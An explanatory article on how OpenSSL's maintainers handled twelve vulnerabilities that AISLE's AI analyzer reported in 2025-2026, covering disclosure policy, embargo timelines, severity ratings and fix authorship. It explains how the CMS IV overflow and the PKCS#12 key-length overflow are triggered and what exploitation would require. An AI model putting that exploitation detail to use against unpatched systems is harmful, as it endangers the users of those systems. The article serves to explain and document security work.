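# How OpenSSL's maintainers received AISLE's AI-generated vulnerability reports in 2026

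## OpenSSL, AISLE and the handling of a vulnerability report

OpenSSL is an open-source software library that encrypts internet traffic. On 27 January 2026 its maintainers released new versions that fixed twelve security flaws. AISLE, a young security company, had reported all twelve and says its AI system found them. Two OpenSSL officials publicly thanked the company and praised the quality of its reports, in statements carried by trade press articles such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. The praise drew notice because the maintainers of other open-source projects had spent 2025 complaining about AI-generated reports, many of which sounded plausible but described flaws that did not exist. Maintainers called these reports "AI slop". The day before the OpenSSL release, the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data,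 had announced the end of his project's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for valid reports. AISLE's own post on the release, *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, focused on this contrast. AISLE uses "zero-day" to mean a flaw that the maintainers did not know about when someone reported it.

### OpenSSL and the people who run it

When a browser opens an "https" page, the browser and server agree on secret keys and encrypt what they send each other. They do this with a protocol called TLS, the successor to SSL. In its announcement of the January versions, OpenSSL (2026) describes its library as a toolkit for SSL/TLS. Programmers build it into their own software so they don't have to write the cryptography themselves. The library also handles related formats, including CMS, for encrypted and signed messages, and PKCS#12, for files that hold private keys and certificates. Several of AISLE's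 findings were in the less used code for these formats.

Most HTTPS websites use OpenSSL, according to ITPro's *Second-ever OpenSSL critical vulnerability teased, 10 years after Heartbleed*. AISLE claims in its press release on the twelve flaws, without citing a source, that more than 95% of IT organisations use it. Operating systems and many other products include their own copies of the library, so a fix protects their users only once each supplier has passed it on. Much of OpenSSL's procedure for security flaws exists for that reason.

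The OpenSSL Foundation and the OpenSSL Corporation run the project together as equals. The Foundation looks after non-commercial communities and the Corporation looks after commercial ones. OpenSSL's *New Governance Structure and New Projects under the Mission* (2024) explains that they took over from a single management committee in 2024. Under the project's bylaws, last amended in December 2025, both organisations schedule releases and must ensure that security issues "are dealt with in an appropriate manner". Committers, the developers who review proposed changes and may add them to the main repository, do the daily work on the code.

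Both officials who praised AISLE work for the OpenSSL Foundation. Tomáš Mráz signed *New OpenSSL Releases* (2026), the public notice of the January release, as the Foundation's Chief Technology Officer. Four months earlier, he was its Public Support and Security Manager. Matt Caswell is the Foundation's Executive Director, according to the programme for the OpenSSL Conference's *OpenSSL Foundation Delivering the Mission* (2026).

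### AISLE and its analyzer

AISLE was founded in 2024 and is based in Prague, according to Evertiq's *Cohere to acquire AISLE to advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI* (2026). It has three founders, whose earlier jobs SecurityWeek listed when the company launched. Ondrej Vlcek, the chief executive, used to run the antivirus company Avast. Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer, had been chief security officer at the security firm Rapid7. Stanislav Fort, the chief scientist, is named on the company's first reports to OpenSSL.

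AISLE sells an AI system that finds flaws in software and proposes fixes, which it calls an analyzer or a "cyber reasoning system". It therefore has a commercial interest in what OpenSSL's maintainers think of its reports. The timing of its launch fits that interest. OpenSSL published AISLE's first three findings on 30 September 2025, and AISLE (2025) announced itself and its product to the public on 16 October. AISLE says it tested the analyzer on live projects, including a target as hard as OpenSSL, because it considered no existing benchmark good enough. It counted a flaw if the maintainers accepted it and gave it a CVE, a public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability. This is a sensible test because the maintainers have no reason to favor an outsider's software, and it also produces excellent advertising. Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, completed its purchase of AISLE in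 November 2026.

By AISLE's account, its AI does nearly all of the work. The analyzer scans the code, analyses what it finds and triages it, deciding whether each suspected flaw is real, whether it matters for security and how urgent it is. Where necessary and possible, it builds a working attack to show that the flaw is real. Then it drafts a patch and checks that the patch works. Staff choose which projects to examine, and they oversee and improve the system, but they don't look for flaws themselves. For prominent projects, they also review the fixes and reports before sending them, which the company says "only rarely changes anything". AISLE's press release (2026) places more emphasis on the staff's role, with Fort describing the twelve flaws as "discovered by AI and validated by our research team".

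All of this is the company's description of its own product. OpenSSL's advisories for the autumn flaws credit a person, "Stanislav Fort (Aisle Research)". They show who sent a report and that OpenSSL accepted it, but not how the sender found the flaw. AISLE's posts on its OpenSSL work also omit the number of false alarms that the analyzer or the staff discarded, which would reveal much about how much the human check contributes. The number mattered less to the maintainers, because they saw only the final reports.

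### The three flaws of autumn 2025

AISLE ran its analyzer on OpenSSL in August 2025, and OpenSSL credited it with three CVEs that autumn. By the end of October, OpenSSL had published four CVEs with 2025 numbers, including these three, and Fort titled his post *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*. OpenSSL rated two of AISLE's three CVEs Moderate and one Low, both below High and Critical on its own scale.

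CVE-2025-9230 was a wrong length check, dating from late 2009, in the code that decrypts password-protected CMS messages. The decrypted block starts with a four-byte header, and one of those bytes gives the length of the key that follows. Before copying the key, the program must check that the block is at least as long as the header and key together. The old code subtracted the four bytes instead of adding them, so it accepted blocks that were too short, then read and wrote a few bytes past the end of the allocated memory. That can crash a program and, at worst, let an attacker run their own code. OpenSSL (2025) nevertheless rated it Moderate in severity, because an attacker was unlikely to succeed and hardly anyone uses this kind of encryption in CMS messages.

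CVE-2025-9231 was a timing leak in OpenSSL's code for producing signatures with SM2, a Chinese standard. The signatures were correct, but on 64-bit ARM processors the time taken by one signing step depended on secret values, so someone who timed enough signatures might be able to work out the private key. Fort describes a proof of concept "demonstrating a potential for remote exploitability". OpenSSL was more cautious, noting that the reporter had not tried to recover a key over a network but that the measurements showed a signal that might allow it. The fix substituted a routine that takes the same time whatever the secret values are.

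CVE-2025-9232, the one rated Low, was exploitable only in the unusual case where an attacker controlled a web address, that address had an IPv6 host, and a particular environment variable was set on the victim's machine. The code then failed to mark where a piece of text ended and read past it. This could crash the program but do nothing worse, and the fix was a single line.

OpenSSL credits Fort with the fixes for the last two flaws, and credits Fort and the developer Viktor Dukhovni jointly with the fix for the first. This is consistent with Fort's account, in which OpenSSL kept the logic of the patch for the CMS flaw but rewrote it for clarity, and accepted the one-line patch unchanged. Their dates differ slightly. Fort says the analyzer found all three flaws between 9 and 16 August and AISLE reported each within hours, while OpenSSL dates the report of the SM2 flaw to 18 August.

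### From private e-mail to public advisory

A vulnerability report is a message, usually private, warning a project's maintainers that its code may have a security flaw. If the flaw became public before a fix existed, attackers could exploit it on any affected system. The reporter and maintainers therefore agree to keep it secret until the fix is released. This arrangement is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy is called the embargo.

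OpenSSL's security policy sets out its part in handling a vulnerability report. OpenSSL revised the policy in June 2026, months after the events of January, so none of the changes applied to the twelve flaws. Mráz's log of the change, *Address some of the issues with the security policy* (2026), lists a request to send one issue per e-mail, a clearer statement of which attacks count, adjusted severity levels, different handling of Low flaws, advice on when to update, and a remark on scores from outside bodies. The rules on advance notice are not on the list, so they were probably much the same in January.

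The process starts with a private e-mail to OpenSSL's security team. AISLE says its e-mails included steps to reproduce the flaw, an analysis of the cause and a proposed patch. Reporters do not have to supply all of this, but each item saves the maintainers work.

OpenSSL then triages the report. In its policy index as of September 2025, the project committed to starting the investigation with its own people and reserved the right to consult outsiders privately. OpenSSL issues no CVE for attacks outside what it promises to resist, even if it improves the code in response. For example, it excludes attacks in which someone who already has a program running on the same machine spies on the timing of another program. That exclusion is probably why it mattered so much whether the SM2 signal could be measured remotely. According to AISLE, most issues reported to OpenSSL turn out not to be vulnerabilities,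 and many of the rest are fixed as ordinary bugs without a CVE.

If OpenSSL accepts the flaw as a vulnerability, it assigns a severity and a CVE, and developers write a fix or rework the one they were sent. They do this privately for anything above Low severity. In September 2025, a customer questioned whether such secrecy works. OpenSSL had announced that a security release, which would fix the first three flaws AISLE had reported, was a week away. Martin Bonner of Entrust wrote to the mailing list that a colleague had needed only fifteen minutes to find the change behind the release in the public code, and asked whether there was any point in being so coy. Mráz replied in *New OpenSSL Releases* (2025) that the colleague had almost certainly found something else. He explained that OpenSSL never adds fixes for flaws above Low to the public repository ahead of a release, and that it would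 add these immediately before the release.

The announcement that prompted the question is a prenotification, which comes in two forms. The public learns only the release date and the severity of the worst flaw, usually a week ahead. Selected organisations get the details and patches earlier, normally two weeks before the release under OpenSSL's revised *Security Policy*. They include makers of operating systems, projects derived from OpenSSL that give it similar notice in return, and some organisations with which OpenSSL has a commercial relationship. OpenSSL can stop notifying any that leak the information. OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) explains that early notice is meant to protect more users from the start. This seems to have worked in September 2025, when, by Fort's account, the Linux distribution Ubuntu shipped patches for seven of its releases on the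 day OpenSSL published.

On release day, OpenSSL adds the fixes to the public code, releases new versions and publishes a security advisory. For each flaw, the advisory lists the severity, the possible consequences, the affected and fixed versions, the date of the report, and the names of the reporter and the fix's author. Only customers who pay for extended support receive patched copies of the oldest versions. The three flaws AISLE reported took between 43 and 52 days to go from report to advisory.

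### The severity levels

How long a flaw stays private depends mostly on its severity. The descriptions here follow the revised policy, so some examples may differ from those in force in January. The handling of Low-severity flaws is the older practice.

| Severity | Typical flaws | How OpenSSL handles them |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Flaws in common configurations that attackers can probably exploit, for instance to steal a server's private keys remotely | Keeps them private and releases new versions as soon as it can |
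| High | Less risky than Critical, because the configuration is less common, only clients have the flaw or an attack is harder | Keeps them private, for no more than a month if it can, and releases new versions |
| Moderate | Flaws that only crash or stall a program, flaws in rarely used protocols, flaws that need local access | Keeps them private until a release that combines several fixes |
| Low | Flaws in the command-line tool alone, or ones that need several unlikely conditions | May fix them in public, without a new release |

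The one-month aim for High flaws applies only where the timing is "something under our control". Moderate flaws have no such target, so the CMS flaw's seven-week wait was within the rules. For Low flaws, OpenSSL was still following the older practice in March 2026, when Mráz (2026) described one in *OpenSSL Security Advisory* and told users to upgrade to versions that did not yet exist.

High and Critical ratings are rare. When OpenSSL dealt with a High flaw in the spring of 2020, the previous High flaw was more than three years old, and the last Critical one dated from 2016. Critical is the newest severity level. OpenSSL's *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015) explains that there were originally three levels, and that High covered everything from a crash to an attacker running code on a server, so users and the press jumped to conclusions whenever OpenSSL announced an upcoming High fix.

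OpenSSL does not use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with which other organisations rate vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. It objects that CVSS does not reflect how widely and variously people use the library, or how likely a given system is to have the vulnerable configuration, though it added this objection to its policy only in June 2026. For example, the CMS flaw could at worst let an attacker run code, but OpenSSL rated it Moderate because few people use the feature. OpenSSL warns that an outside body's CVSS score for a CVE "might severely differ" from its own rating.

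## The disclosure of the twelve flaws, from first report to release

AISLE reported the twelve flaws to OpenSSL over almost four months, and OpenSSL released all the fixes on 27 January 2026. OpenSSL rated one flaw High, one Moderate and ten Low. *OpenSSL Security Advisory (corrected)* (Mráz, 2026) gives the severity, report date and fix author for each. The table lists the flaws in the order AISLE reported them, with the number of days from each report to the release.

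| CVE | Where the flaw was | Severity | Reported | Days to release | Author of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-11187 | Integrity check on PKCS#12 files | Moderate | 11 September 2025 | 138 | Tomáš Mráz |
| CVE-2025-66199 | Compressed certificates in TLS | Low | 8 November 2025 | 80 | Tomas Dulka and Stanislav Fort (both AISLE) |
| CVE-2025-68160 | Line-buffering filter | Low | 1 December 2025 | 57 | Stanislav Fort (AISLE) and Neil Horman |
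| CVE-2025-15468 | Cipher lookup | Low | 13 December 2025 | 45 | Stanislav Fort (AISLE) |
| CVE-2025-15469 | Command-line signing tool | Low | 13 December 2025 | 45 | Viktor Dukhovni |
| CVE-2025-15467 | Encrypted CMS messages | High | 14 December 2025 | 44 | Igor Ustinov |
| CVE-2025-69418 | OCB, an encryption mode | Low | 16 December 2025 | 42 | Stanislav Fort (AISLE) |
| CVE-2025-69419 | Names in PKCS#12 files | Low | 16 December 2025 | 42 | Norbert Pócs |
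| CVE-2025-69420 | Timestamp verification | Low | 16 December 2025 | 42 | Bob Beck |
| CVE-2025-69421 | Decryption of PKCS#12 files | Low | 21 December 2025 | 37 | Luigino Camastra (AISLE) |
| CVE-2026-22795 | Parsing of PKCS#12 files | Low | 8 January 2026 | 19 | Bob Beck |
| CVE-2026-22796 | Signature checks in PKCS#7, the predecessor of CMS | Low | 8 January 2026 | 19 | Bob Beck |

Eight of the twelve reports arrived in the first three weeks of December. The median wait was about six weeks.

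### How long OpenSSL kept the flaws private

If OpenSSL's one-month aim for High flaws already applied in January, OpenSSL missed it by two weeks. AISLE reported the High flaw on 14 December, and OpenSSL reserved a CVE number for it on 6 January, according to *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), an entry in the public CVE list maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. Ustinov's fix, which removes three lines of code and adds two, is dated 12 January in openSUSE's *Compare commits*, where the Linux distributor SUSE published the OpenSSL patches it had applied to its own package.

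By the date on the fix, 29 of the 44 days had passed, many of them over Christmas and New Year. A release on 12 January would just have met the one-month aim. The remaining 15 days match the two weeks' notice that OpenSSL normally gives selected organisations. In 2020, OpenSSL wrote that it wanted to keep issues private for as short a time as possible and also to warn distributors in advance. With two weeks set aside for the warning, a one-month limit leaves about two weeks for triage, the fix and its review, which is tight for a report that arrives in mid-December.

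The Moderate flaw took much longer, 138 days. That broke no rule, because OpenSSL sets no time limit for Moderate flaws. But its policy also includes the general principle that embargoes should last "days and weeks, not months or years". The 138 days don't fit that principle, and the certificate flaw's 80 days don't fit it well either.

The Moderate flaw's long wait came mostly after triage. MITRE's *CVE-2025-11187* (2026) shows that OpenSSL reserved the number on 30 September, 19 days after AISLE's report and the same day it published AISLE's three autumn flaws. OpenSSL had presumably accepted the report by then. The flaw missed the September release, which would have required a fix within five days of the report to give distributors the usual two weeks' notice. AISLE sent a follow-up report on 21 November, and Mráz's fix is dated 8 January, 100 days after OpenSSL reserved the number.

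How long a flaw waited for a fix seems to have depended mostly on when AISLE found it, and little on how difficult it was to fix. Eight OpenSSL developers wrote or prepared the fixes for nine of the twelve flaws between 7 and 12 January, although the reports dated from September to late December. OpenSSL also reserved CVE numbers in batches. MITRE's *CVE-2025-15468* (2026) shows that OpenSSL reserved the number for the cipher lookup flaw about 26 seconds after the number for the flaw rated High.

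### The second finder of the Moderate flaw

On 14 October 2025, 33 days after AISLE's first report, OpenSSL received another report of the Moderate flaw. OpenSSL names the sender only as "Hamza (Metadust)" and describes the report as independent. AISLE reported this flaw first, so its claim to have found all twelve is still correct, but someone else also found this one.

An embargo protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. OpenSSL knew from 14 October that a second party had found this one within about a month of the first, and it kept the flaw private for another 105 days. Hamza reported it, but an attacker would have had good reason to keep it secret. A longer embargo gives attackers more time to find a flaw that users don't yet know to protect themselves against.

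Only one of the twelve flaws is known to have had a second finder, which is too little evidence to estimate how often such flaws are found twice. Other people may have found some of them without telling OpenSSL, and most of the twelve were private for only about six weeks, which left less time for anyone to find them again. The flaw with the known second finder posed limited danger, because an attacker has to get the victim's software to open a malicious PKCS#12 file, and programs seldom accept such files from strangers. MITRE's entry for the flaw contains no sign of an attack. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only that a proof of concept existed, and linked to Metadust's.

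Still, Hamza's report was an early case of a flaw having more than one finder, which later became more common. For one Low-severity flaw that OpenSSL published on 7 April 2026, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.3* names eight finders, including three from a Tencent laboratory and one from AISLE.

### Who wrote the fixes

OpenSSL credits AISLE's staff with five of the twelve fixes, four of them alone and one jointly with the OpenSSL developer Neil Horman. All five were for flaws rated Low in severity. OpenSSL's own developers fixed the High flaw, the Moderate flaw and the other five Low ones.

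AISLE likewise writes that OpenSSL directly incorporated its recommended fixes for five of the twelve CVEs. It also claims that for all twelve, its proposals "either informed or were directly adopted by the OpenSSL team".

The patches that SUSE published complicate even the count of five. Git, which stores OpenSSL's code, records an author for every change, and for all five that author is an OpenSSL developer. This doesn't contradict the credits. The patch for the certificate flaw lists Ustinov as the author but includes a note that Dulka and Fort of AISLE proposed it. The developers probably took AISLE's code, adjusted it where they wanted, and submitted it under their own names.

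Four of the five fixes were also very short. The one for cipher lookup added two lines, which make the function stop if it has found no cipher. The fix for PKCS#12 decryption added five lines, the one for certificates added six, and the one for OCB added eight and removed two. Changes like these are easy to write once someone has explained the flaw, so most of AISLE's contribution was in the explanation. The fix for the line-buffering filter was more substantial, adding 26 lines and removing six, and is the one Horman shares the credit for.

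The claim that AISLE's proposals informed all the other fixes is harder to check, because AISLE's post doesn't include the proposals. The claim is at least plausible for four of the seven, including the High and Moderate flaws, because the fix came after the report. OpenSSL found part of the timestamp flaw itself. Beck noted in his patch that the report concerned one function and that he had found the same mistake in a second.

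The fixes for the other three flaws are dated before AISLE's reports. Pócs's fix for the flaw involving names in PKCS#12 files is dated 11 December, five days before AISLE reported it. Beck fixed the other two in a single patch dated 7 January, a day before AISLE reported them. He wrote that LibreSSL, a separate project derived from OpenSSL, had already fixed some of these mistakes, and that a scan for similar code had found others.

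AISLE may still have influenced Beck's patch for the two January flaws. In December it had reported the timestamp flaw, which involved the same kind of mistake, using a piece of data without checking its type. Beck's patches for the timestamp flaw and the two January flaws have the same date and time, down to the second. This suggests that he did the work in one go and then split it, so AISLE's December report may have prompted his search. Git's dates are not conclusive, since a change can keep its original date when a developer edits it later. But on the available dates, "in each case" is a stronger claim than the patches support.

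AISLE reported flaws for which OpenSSL already had fixes. Its analyzer may have been scanning code that didn't yet include the fixes, or AISLE may have noticed that what looked like an ordinary bug fix also closed a security hole.

### Which fixes were public before 27 January

Fixes for three of the ten Low flaws were almost certainly public before the release. These are the same three whose fixes seem to predate AISLE's reports. Two patches contain the fixes, and each links to a pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenSSL's public repository. SUSE's copies of the patches already include the reviewers' names and a note that OpenSSL had merged the changes, but not the exact merge dates. The fix for names in PKCS#12 files may have been visible from mid-December.

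Anyone who saw these changes would have had to work out for themselves that the patches mattered for security. Neither patch mentions a CVE, and Pócs titled his "Check return code of UTF8_putc".

The descriptions of the fixes for the other nine flaws include CVE numbers and don't link to a public pull request. Two of them refer instead to entries in a separate repository called "srt", probably short for OpenSSL's Security Response Team. So OpenSSL seems to have developed the fixes for the High and Moderate flaws in private, along with seven of the ten Low fixes. This agrees with Mráz's promise of secrecy to the mailing list in September, which covered only flaws above Low.

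OpenSSL may have come close to breaking that promise. According to its list of code changes, developers merged deliberately malformed PKCS#12 files to test the fix for the Moderate flaw on the afternoon of 26 January. If the files became public at once, an attacker watching the repository would have had about a day's head start. But the listed time is that of the merge, which OpenSSL may have made in a private copy first.

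### Why ten Low flaws came out with a High one

At the time, OpenSSL could have fixed all the Low flaws in public without issuing new versions. The advisory doesn't explain why OpenSSL held most of those fixes until it released the one for the High flaw, but OpenSSL (2015) described its general reasoning a year after adopting its first security policy. It used severity to balance the need for fast fixes against the burden that each upgrade puts on users.

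That burden is considerable for the maintainers too, because OpenSSL was updating seven versions of the library and the flaws affected them unevenly. OpenSSL's release announcement lists all twelve fixes for versions 3.6.1 and 3.5.5, eleven for 3.4.4, ten for 3.3.6 and eight for 3.0.19. Two old versions, which only paying customers receive, got seven and three. In total, the twelve flaws required 63 fixes. The High-severity flaw required new versions in any case, so including the Low-severity fixes saved users a second upgrade. But users waited about two and a half weeks longer for fixes that OpenSSL had mostly written by 9 January.

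In March 2026, OpenSSL fixed a Low flaw without releasing a new version, and the response shows the problem with that approach. One user replied on OpenSSL's mailing list to ask for special versions containing only that fix, warning that security scanners would otherwise prompt people all weekend to upgrade to versions that didn't exist. Five days later, Dimitri Ledkov replied to OpenSSL that the flaw had a score in the US government's vulnerability database that several scanners class as High.

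In June, Mráz recorded a policy change that made OpenSSL treat Low flaws like Moderate ones by default, much as it had done in January. By late October, OpenSSL had gone back to fixing Low flaws in public.

### The final week

On 20 January, Mráz publicly announced that the new versions would appear on 27 January between 13:00 and 17:00 UTC, and that the most serious flaw fixed in each of them was rated High. Read literally, this was wrong for the two old versions reserved for paying customers. The High flaw didn't affect them, and OpenSSL fixed only Low-rated flaws in them. Mráz didn't say in the notice what the flaws were, how many there were or who had found them.

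Distributors seem to have known much more. The usual two weeks' notice would have reached them around 13 January, and openSUSE's records fit that. SUSE gave the twelve flaws consecutive bug numbers, more than 400 below that of another bug in the same update, so it probably opened all twelve together some time earlier. Its update, with patches for all twelve, is stamped 14:04 UTC on release day. If OpenSSL's timestamps are also in UTC, it was still preparing the last of its own versions at about that time.

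Early access is especially useful to distributors because many patch older versions of OpenSSL instead of adopting the new one. SUSE added the patches to version 3.5.0, and Debian issued corrected packages based on 3.0.18 and 3.5.4 (*DSA-6113-1*). Distributors have to fit each patch to the older code and test the result, and attackers can start studying the fixes as soon as they are public.

The advisory followed by e-mail at 15:20 UTC but described only ten of the twelve flaws. It left out CVE-2026-22795 and CVE-2026-22796, the two that AISLE had reported last. Mráz sent a corrected advisory 28 minutes later, with the two missing numbers in the subject line. The mistake affected only the text, since SUSE's update already included the fix for both. OpenSSL had handled these two in public, separately from the main batch, which may be why the first advisory left them out. The omission did little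 harm because both flaws were rated Low and could at worst crash a program.

FreeBSD, an operating system that includes OpenSSL, began adding the fixes to its code at 19:14 UTC, about three and a half hours after the corrected advisory. FreeBSD (2026) published its own advisory at 22:29 UTC. All twelve flaws affected its newest version, eight affected version 14.3 and seven affected 13.5. Version 13.5 still used OpenSSL 1.1.1, for which OpenSSL supplied fixes only to paying customers, but FreeBSD's users got them free on the same day. FreeBSD credited all the flaws to "Aisle Research" and didn't mention Metadust.

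OpenSSL's first description of the High-severity flaw was too narrow. It said the flaw affected one type of encrypted CMS message, called AuthEnvelopedData. On 10 February, according to OpenSSL, Jan Lübbe of the German company Pengutronix reported that it also affected the older and more common EnvelopedData type. *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)* (Mráz, 2026) corrected the description on 25 February. The list of fixed versions stayed the same, so anyone who had installed the January release was already protected.

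## Three of the reports and how OpenSSL judged them

OpenSSL's maintainers rated the two most serious of the twelve flaws High and Moderate. In both, the software used a length supplied by an outsider without checking it properly, and wrote past the end of a buffer, a block of memory with a limited size. The third flaw described here, rated Low, left the end of a message unencrypted.

### The High flaw: an oversized value in encrypted messages

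CVE-2025-15467 was in the code that decrypts CMS messages, which are used in secure e-mail and some document-signing systems. Many of these messages use a cipher such as AES-GCM, which encrypts the content and produces an authentication tag, a check value that reveals tampering. The sender includes an initialization vector (IV), a value that changes with every message so that the same text never encrypts to the same result twice. The IV isn't secret, and the recipient needs it to start decrypting.

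OpenSSL reserved 16 bytes for the IV on the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps temporary data and the addresses that determine which code it runs next. AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* traces the error through two calls to the same helper function. The first call only measured the IV, and the second copied it, using the measured length as the maximum number of bytes to copy. The limit was therefore the length of the IV in the message, and a 40-byte IV would have overrun the buffer by 24 bytes. The next line of code copied the oversized IV to a second location and overflowed that as well.

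The helper function was easy to misread. It copies no more bytes than the caller allows but always returns the full length of the data, so that the caller can tell whether anything is missing. *Correct handling of AEAD-encrypted CMS with inadmissibly long IV* (Ustinov, 2026) replaced the two calls with one that copies at most 16 bytes, and made OpenSSL reject the message if the returned length is greater than 16. It also added comments in three places explaining the return value, and a test to check that an overlong IV causes an ordinary error and not a crash.

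The overflow happened before authentication, which made it much more dangerous. Normally, the tag lets a recipient reject a message that an attacker has forged or altered. But OpenSSL has to read the IV before it can check the tag, so the check came too late to prevent the overflow. An attacker needed no valid key, only a program that would try to decrypt the message.

Any application that used OpenSSL 3.0 or later to decrypt CMS messages from strangers was at risk. According to AISLE, OpenSSL's older PKCS#7 decryption functions never reach the faulty code. OpenSSL's advisory mentions "PKCS#7 content", but this presumably means content that a program passes to the newer CMS functions. Much software that includes OpenSSL never decrypts CMS messages from strangers. For example, the flaw didn't affect Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, according to a daily.dev summary of the project's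 assessment.

OpenSSL rated the flaw High because it could crash a program and might let an attacker run code remotely. The advisory doesn't explain why OpenSSL didn't rate it Critical, a rating that requires the affected configuration to be common and an attack to be likely. Decrypting CMS messages is a much less common use of OpenSSL than TLS. Running code through this flaw is also hard on a modern system, because compilers can place secret values next to buffers to detect an overrun and operating systems randomise memory addresses. AISLE thinks an attacker would probably need another flaw to leak some of these values or addresses.

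Crashing a program was much easier. cvefeed.io, a site that tracks CVEs, lists a working crash demonstration from 28 January, the day after the release. It also lists a demonstration from 30 January that its author describes as executing commands, but the author's one-line description doesn't include which protections were switched on.

### The 9.8 score

On 29 January, the US agency CISA gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10, which is in the critical range. heise online's *OpenSSL* called one of the twelve flaws critical but noted that OpenSSL had rated it High.

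On 19 March, CISA lowered the score to 8.8, which CVSS also labels high. It changed only one of the eight inputs. CISA had first assumed that an attack needed no action by the victim, but now assumed that it needed some. Either assumption can be right, depending on how the library is used. A person may have to open a malicious e-mail, but a mail server that decrypts messages automatically would process it without anyone's help. In MITRE's entry for the flaw, CISA's revised assessment lists user interaction as required but also classes the attack as automatable, a combination that is hard to apply to any single use of the library.

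This is much the same objection OpenSSL has to CVSS in general. CISA also rated the attack's complexity as low both times, although OpenSSL and AISLE agree that running code depends on getting past the system's protections. The 9.8 is therefore weak evidence that OpenSSL underrated the flaw, especially since CISA withdrew it within two months.

### Jan Lübbe's finding

OpenSSL's first description of the flaw covered only AuthEnvelopedData, the CMS message type designed for authenticated encryption. In February, Lübbe pointed out that it also affected the older EnvelopedData. An attacker can exploit the older type even if honest senders never use AES-GCM in it, because the attacker writes the message.

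OpenSSL's *Stack buffer overflow in CMS (Auth)EnvelopedData parsing* (2026) added the second type to the title, the summary and the description of vulnerable applications, and kept the High rating. The original fix protected both types because the error was in the function that reads the cipher's settings.

The narrow description remained unchanged for 29 days. It could mislead people who used it to decide whether they needed to update or which messages to filter out. By 28 January someone had published a scanner that, according to its description on cvefeed.io, looked for overlong IVs in AuthEnvelopedData. If it checked only that type, it would miss attacks that used the other type.

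It isn't clear whether AISLE had noticed the second type. Its undated article names only AuthEnvelopedData in the heading but describes an attack with EnvelopedData. OpenSSL credits this finding to Lübbe alone.

### The Moderate flaw: a key that didn't fit

CVE-2025-11187 was in the code that checks password-protected PKCS#12 files. The program that creates such a file adds a message authentication code (MAC), a check value computed from the contents and a secret key. In one method, PBMAC1, OpenSSL derives the secret key from the password using PBKDF2. The file contains PBKDF2's settings, including the key length and the salt, which is random data that PBKDF2 mixes with the password.

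OpenSSL had a 64-byte buffer on the stack for the derived key but didn't check the key length given in the file. PBKDF2 produces as many bytes as the program requests. In AISLE's example, a file sets the length to 500 bytes, so OpenSSL writes 436 bytes past the end of the buffer.

A separate problem was that the code always treated the salt field as a string of bytes, although the format also lets it contain a reference to some other source. If the field contained anything other than bytes, OpenSSL could try to read from an invalid memory address and crash.

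OpenSSL checks the MAC to detect tampering with the file, but here, too, the check came too late, because OpenSSL overran the buffer while preparing for it. *File openssl-CVE-2025-11187.patch of Package openssl-3* (Mráz, 2026) puts both checks before the derivation. OpenSSL now rejects the file unless the salt is a string of bytes and the key length is between 1 and 64. It also rejects files that omit the key length, as the PBMAC1 standard requires.

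An attacker can control the length of the stack overflow, and OpenSSL acknowledged that it might allow an attacker to run code. OpenSSL still rated it only Moderate because people normally use PKCS#12 files to store their own private keys, so applications seldom accept them from strangers. Red Hat, a Linux distributor, also rated the flaw Moderate for the same reason. In MITRE's entry, CISA gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.1 (medium), treating the attack as a local one that needs the victim's help.

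AISLE gives four reasons for the moderate score: untrusted files are rare, a victim has to open one, modern systems have protections, and the flaw lies outside OpenSSL's FIPS modules, the parts that organisations use to meet a US government standard for cryptography. The last two apply equally to the flaw in CMS, so they can't explain why this one got a lower rating. The important difference is that an attacker can reach the CMS code by sending a stranger an encrypted e-mail, but has to persuade the stranger to import a key file to reach this code, which is harder.

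The contents of the overflow also differ, although OpenSSL doesn't cite this as a reason. In the CMS flaw, OpenSSL copied the attacker's bytes onto the stack. In the PKCS#12 flaw, the extra bytes came from PBKDF2, so the attacker could choose their number but not directly choose their values. This probably makes the PKCS#12 flaw harder to use for running code, but no harder to use for causing a crash.

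For some users, such as those running Node.js, the Moderate flaw still mattered more than the High one. Daily.dev's summary lists three of the twelve flaws as affecting Node.js, all through PKCS#12 files, and the Moderate flaw was the most severe of the three. But the Node.js project considered the risk small enough to fix them in its regular releases.

Fort sent AISLE's first report alone and the follow-up, on 21 November, with his colleague Petr Šimeček. OpenSSL doesn't say what the follow-up added. It may have covered the salt or shown more clearly what the overflow could do. Mráz's patch names both men as reporters without separating their contributions, so neither guess can be checked.

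### The Low flaw: four unencrypted bytes

CVE-2025-69418 was in the code for OCB, an encryption method that also produces an authentication tag. OCB works on blocks of 16 bytes and handles any remainder separately. On processors with built-in encryption support, OpenSSL gives all the full blocks to a fast routine. The old code then left its pointers, which mark its place in the input and output, at the start instead of moving them past the finished blocks.

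Suppose a program encrypts a 20-byte message. The fast routine correctly encrypts the first 16 bytes, but the code for the remainder then processes the first four bytes of the message instead of the last four. The last four can remain readable, and because the tag doesn't cover them, an attacker could change them without the recipient noticing. The flaw exposed between one and 15 bytes, depending on the message's length, or none if the length was a multiple of 16.

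This is a serious failure for encryption code, and it produces no crash or error message. It doesn't fit heise online's statement that attackers could essentially use the ten Low flaws for denial of service. Tests that look only for crashes would miss it. Finding it requires a person or program to compare what the code does with what it should do.

OpenSSL rated it Low because hardly any program would trigger it. Most programs use EVP, OpenSSL's general interface for encryption, which passes the full blocks and the remainder to the OCB code in separate calls, so the pointers can't end up in the wrong place. The flaw affected only programs that called the low-level OCB functions directly and passed full blocks and a remainder in a single call, on a processor with the fast routine. OpenSSL named no program that did this, and TLS doesn't use OCB.

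Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-69418* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 4.0, or medium, so here again the outside score sounds worse than OpenSSL's rating.

The fix multiplies the number of finished blocks by 16 and moves both pointers forward by the result. In the 20-byte example, the code for the remainder now starts at byte 17. *File openssl-CVE-2025-69418.patch of Package openssl-3* (Pócs, 2026) makes the same change for encryption and decryption. It doesn't mention Fort, whom OpenSSL credits with the fix.

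### What AISLE's reports contained

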